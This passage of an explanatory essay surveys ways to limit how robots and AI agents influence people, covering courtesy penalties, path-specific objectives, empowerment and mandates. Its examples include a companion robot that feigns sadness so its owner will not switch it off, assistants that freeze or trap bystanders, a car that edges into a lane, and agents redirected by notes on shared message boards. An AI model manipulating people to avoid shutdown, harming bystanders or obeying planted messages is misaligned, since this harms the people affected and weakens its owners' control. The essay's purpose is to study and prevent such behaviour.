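In the last row, the driver would have to brake anyway, so the car is not penalized for finishing the merge. The paper's simulations show the same effect at a junction where a human driver wants to turn right in front of a robot car. The robot car went first when the baseline was a car that kept its speed, but it slowed down and let her turn with either of the other baselines.

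Carrying on as before is also the easiest baseline to exploit. The simulated car replans every tenth of a second. If each small move towards the next lane becomes part of the baseline for the following move, a car could push its way into the lane in steps too small to be penalised much.

The weight is also hard to set, but one option is to learn it from people. The researchers fitted a model to 100 lane changes recorded on a Californian freeway, and adding courtesy brought its paths closer to those of real drivers in 53 other lane changes. However, they warn that robot cars perhaps should not copy human drivers, and suggest that designers might make the cars more courteous than people, particularly when the cars carry no passengers.

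A penalty protects only the people it covers. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the robot car's lane, so the car had to use the oncoming lane to get past. When the researchers put a high enough weight on courtesy to the oncoming driver, the robot car backed up to block the car behind it, so that the oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. The penalty did not cover the car behind. How to be courteous to everyone on a busy road remains an open problem.

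The penalty also relies on the software's estimate of what a person minds. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), participants generally rated less selfish cars as more considerate. But they gave the lowest rating to a car that optimized only the human's reward, so a car that acts entirely on its estimate of what a person wants may still annoy them.

### Ignoring gains that come through people

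Designers cannot set a penalty for an effect if they don't know how bad it is, and few would want to put a number on a change in somebody's political beliefs. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving such changes out of the system's calculation. The method generalises the approach described earlier, in which using a predicted delivery time removed a robot's incentive to block doors.

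They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Let $Z$ be the delicate part, $a$ the action the robot is considering, $\bar a$ a default action and $\pi$ the policy it will follow afterwards. The robot scores the action by

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

The robot is scored on the reward it would get from action $a$ if the delicate part, $Z$, developed as it would have under the default action. Since $Z$ is the same in this calculation whatever the robot does, the robot gains nothing by changing it.

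In one example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. A robot with an ordinary planner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If designers treat the person's position as delicate, the planner scores each action as if the person were still in the way, so the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot uses the short path, because it ignores only the changes it would cause itself. It still has no reason to rescue the person, because the method only removes an incentive to cause harm.

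The method can be too strict for the merge. If designers protect the driver's speed, the car scores a merge as if she would not slow down. That score is −100, so the car waits forever, and merging by influence is in effect banned. The method is better suited to slow changes that a robot can avoid causing while still doing its job, such as a shift in its owner's tastes.

The method also fails if engineers misidentify the routes of influence. Suppose a companion robot earns a point for each minute it stays on. It can gain 20 minutes an evening by giving its owner a taste for late films, or 30 by looking sad when she reaches for the switch. If the engineers remove the reward for changing her tastes but overlook her mood, the robot will stop promoting films but will look sad to gain the 30 minutes.

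Even with the right routes, designers have to estimate how the delicate part would have developed without the robot's influence. Experiments generally can't reveal this for effects that last more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to observe what they are protecting, which is difficult if it is a belief.

Removing a system's incentive to influence people does not prevent it from influencing them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed but did not stop the change in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some change. Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if the system's side effects are mostly harmless.

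### Motion that shows what comes next

A robot can also move so that people can tell early what it is going to do. Roboticists call such motion legible, and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, is well known for work on it. *Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings* (2025) also treats conveying intent, through movement or explicit signals, as part of navigating among people.

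Suppose a pedestrian thinks an approaching delivery robot is equally likely to pass on her left or her right. If the robot takes the quickest route, which starts straight ahead in both cases, she learns nothing from its first few metres. Now suppose it veers left at once, as 90% of robots that pass on the left do, but only 10% of those that pass on the right. She can then be 90% sure that it will pass on her left, though the robot travels slightly further. To choose such a movement, the robot needs a model of how people interpret motion, and it will mislead them if it veers left only to avoid a puddle.

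Legibility conflicts directly with the 2022 remedy for lost influence, which kept people unsure of the robot's objective. Legibility protects drivers from a car that bluffs by starting to merge when it would pull back if they didn't make room. It doesn't limit the influence of a car that never pulls back, because a driver who understands earlier that the car is coming over makes room earlier.

### Keeping people's options open

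Another approach rewards the robot for preserving or increasing a person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions determine what happens next. If $A$ is her sequence of actions over the next $H$ steps and $S_H$ is the situation at the end, her empowerment in situation $s$ is

$$E = I(A;\,S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much an observer could learn about the outcome from a person's actions. Suppose a shopper picks one of four exits at random. Her choice determines where she ends up, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a robot blocks two of the exits, and she stays where she is whenever she picks a blocked one, her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits.

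This idea is appealing because the robot doesn't have to know what she wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) used it to train software assistants that let a person take over when there is an important decision to make. On difficult coding problems, the assistants nearly tripled a simulated programmer's success rate over a baseline, an average increase of 192%. The paper's study with real people had only 18 participants.

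But helping one person can take options away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander on a small grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

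| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

One assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because opening the corner would not have helped the user. The assistants that served the user's goal often froze the bystander, perhaps because they treated its movements as noise. Those trained to empower the user assumed that the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to freeze it.

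The percentages measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, not how much they lost. The simulated bystanders also never learned to respond differently, though real people might.

Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved significantly less. The original assistant had harmed the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts in this set, a much higher rate than in the main experiment, so these layouts may not be typical. The method also requires the assistant to know which actions every bystander can take, which is unrealistic on a busy pavement.

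A robot that maximises the sum of people's empowerment can still sacrifice one person's. Suppose it can leave its user with 4 bits and a bystander with 0, or give them 2 and 1.5. The totals are 4 and 3.5, so it traps the bystander. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a total that penalises inequality and risk. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds the requirement that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must increase the total. Adding the square roots of people's empowerment, for example, meets this requirement. The two choices then score 2 and about 2.64, so the robot leaves the bystander some freedom. Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that such objectives might be safer than maximising people's welfare directly.

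These methods do not prevent every kind of manipulation. For example, if a companion robot's sad face dissuades its owner from pressing a switch, a measure of the actions available to her will not change, because the switch still works.

### Sending new commitments back to the owner

A robot may also influence people because somebody else has redirected it. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes that AI agents work within a mandate, the set of actions and commitments a person has authorised. Agents could do a great deal within their mandate without step-by-step approval, but would refer any commitment outside it to their user. The proposal covers robots and household devices as well as software.

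For example, a neighbour's robot might ask yours to carry a parcel upstairs. If you have authorised small favours, yours can agree. If the other robot then offers the use of its charger in return for the same favour every evening, yours should ask you first. Sunehag warns that without this rule, requests passed between devices could gradually redirect their work to purposes that nobody authorised. The same concern applies to orders from people a device has not been assigned to follow, and to wishes it infers from someone's gaze or behaviour.

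The proposal draws on the attack that METR reported in August 2026, in which AI agents read notes on shared message boards, abandoned their assigned tasks and joined collective projects. Sunehag also argues that human direction can save work, because agents with standing assignments don't have to find partners or negotiate roles, although supervising them takes work too.

The case for mandates is theoretical, and they would be hard to word. A narrow mandate would make the robot ask so many questions that its owner would tire, like the supervisor who approves requests unread. A broad one, such as "help the neighbours", would allow the nightly parcel run if each request arrived separately. A robot seeking a wider mandate could also influence its owner's answer by how it phrased the question. Referring decisions to the owner, like waiting in the off-switch game, therefore helps only if she can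 judge well.

An owner's mandate gives strangers little protection, since the owner could authorise a robot to push through a crowd. The mandate must also require a robot to obey outsiders with legal authority, or a robot car might ignore a police officer because its owner never told it to obey one. A merging car has no time to ask its owner, so its mandate would have to specify in advance how small a gap it may take.

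### Looking for ethical hazards

Engineers usually assess a machine's hazards before releasing it. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, extends this assessment beyond physical injury. According to *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), the guide's 2016 edition defines an ethical hazard as a potential source of ethical harm, which is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. A companion robot's feigned sadness could therefore be a hazard even if the harm were too slight for the EU AI Act's ban. The same paper advises developers to identify such hazards early, because they are harder to correct in a finished system.

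The IEEE, an engineering association, started project P7008 to write a standard on nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. That topic is much closer to influence.

A definition doesn't tell engineers how to find hazards, but existing safety methods may help. Javed, Muram and Punnekkat, in *Controlling interactions with other systems*, describe a process that uses guide words to prompt a team to imagine failures. They apply it to a quarry where driverless vehicles carry rock alongside loaders and excavators with human operators. Their guidance is about unsafe interactions and does not cover influence as such, but the same words can be applied to a car that edges over so that a driver will slow down:

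| Guide word | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| No | She does not slow down |
| More | She brakes so hard that the car behind hits her |
| Late | She slows only after the robot car has lost its chance to pull back |
| Incorrect | She thinks the robot car is swerving out of control and steers into another lane |

The method depends on the team's imagination. It would probably catch a driver who fails to brake, but might miss drivers across a city becoming more aggressive over several months.

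### Testing what happens to bystanders

Measurement can show how often people give way to a robot and what they lose by doing so. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots that move among people, uses four numerical measures of efficient navigation and six of the robot's effect on people. The latter include the share of time the robot spends in the intimate, personal, social and public zones around the nearest person, and an estimate of the total social impact that the robot and the people have on one another.

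Measuring distance alone can be misleading, because a robot that frightens everyone out of its way would spend little time in anybody's personal space. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) offers a way to detect this by measuring each party's share in defusing a possible collision ("responsibility") and how much each party's actions make the conflict worse ("engagement"). Suppose a robot and a pedestrian would have collided but pass a metre apart, and her change of course accounts for 80 centimetres of that. On a simple version of the measure, her share of the responsibility is 80%. According to the paper, people often do most of the avoiding when they meet robots in public places, which may be tolerable when robots are rare but a nuisance once there are many.

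A test for influence also needs to measure whether the robot gains. Testers could run it through the same crossing under two policies, one that waits for a gap and one that edges forward, as 30 people pass each time. The results might look like this:

| | Waits for a gap | Edges forward |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's crossing time | 20 seconds | 12 seconds |
| People who stop or step aside | 10% | 45% |
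| Average delay per person | 0.2 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The robot saves 8 seconds by edging forward but delays the pedestrians by a total of 39 seconds. Its own records would show only the time saved. Testers should also check each person's delay as well as the average, since a single wheelchair user might account for 20 of those seconds. They would need to repeat the test over weeks to see whether people learn to resist.

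### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What it limits | Who is protected | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for costs | Losses compared with a baseline | People included in the penalty, often only one | Driving simulations and a better fit to recorded lane changes |
| Path-specific objective | Gains through a protected route | People whose delicate states the designers identified | A toy problem and a simulated recommender |
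| Legible motion | Influence that relies on uncertainty | People who can see and interpret the robot | Indirect: less random policies earned a simulated car more with real people |
| Empowerment | Loss of options | The user, and bystanders only if the reward counts them | Simulated programmers and grids, and one small user study |
| Mandate | Unauthorised commitments and redirection | Mainly the user | A theoretical argument |
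| Ethical hazard assessment | Harms that assessors foresee | Anyone the assessors think of | Professional guidance |
| Bystander test | Nothing by itself, but it shows where limits are needed | People who pass the robot | Measures of navigation, but no complete test of influence |

Designers can combine these approaches, but penalties, path-specific objectives and empowerment all depend on predicting what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. If all three use the same faulty model of human behavior to make these predictions, they can all miss the same harm.

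A simpler safeguard is a separate component that checks the robot's decisions. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* calls this component a "governor". It could block any merge into a gap shorter than a fixed length. Such a rule doesn't require predicting how the other driver will respond and is much easier to verify, but it will sometimes make the car wait when the driver would have let it in.
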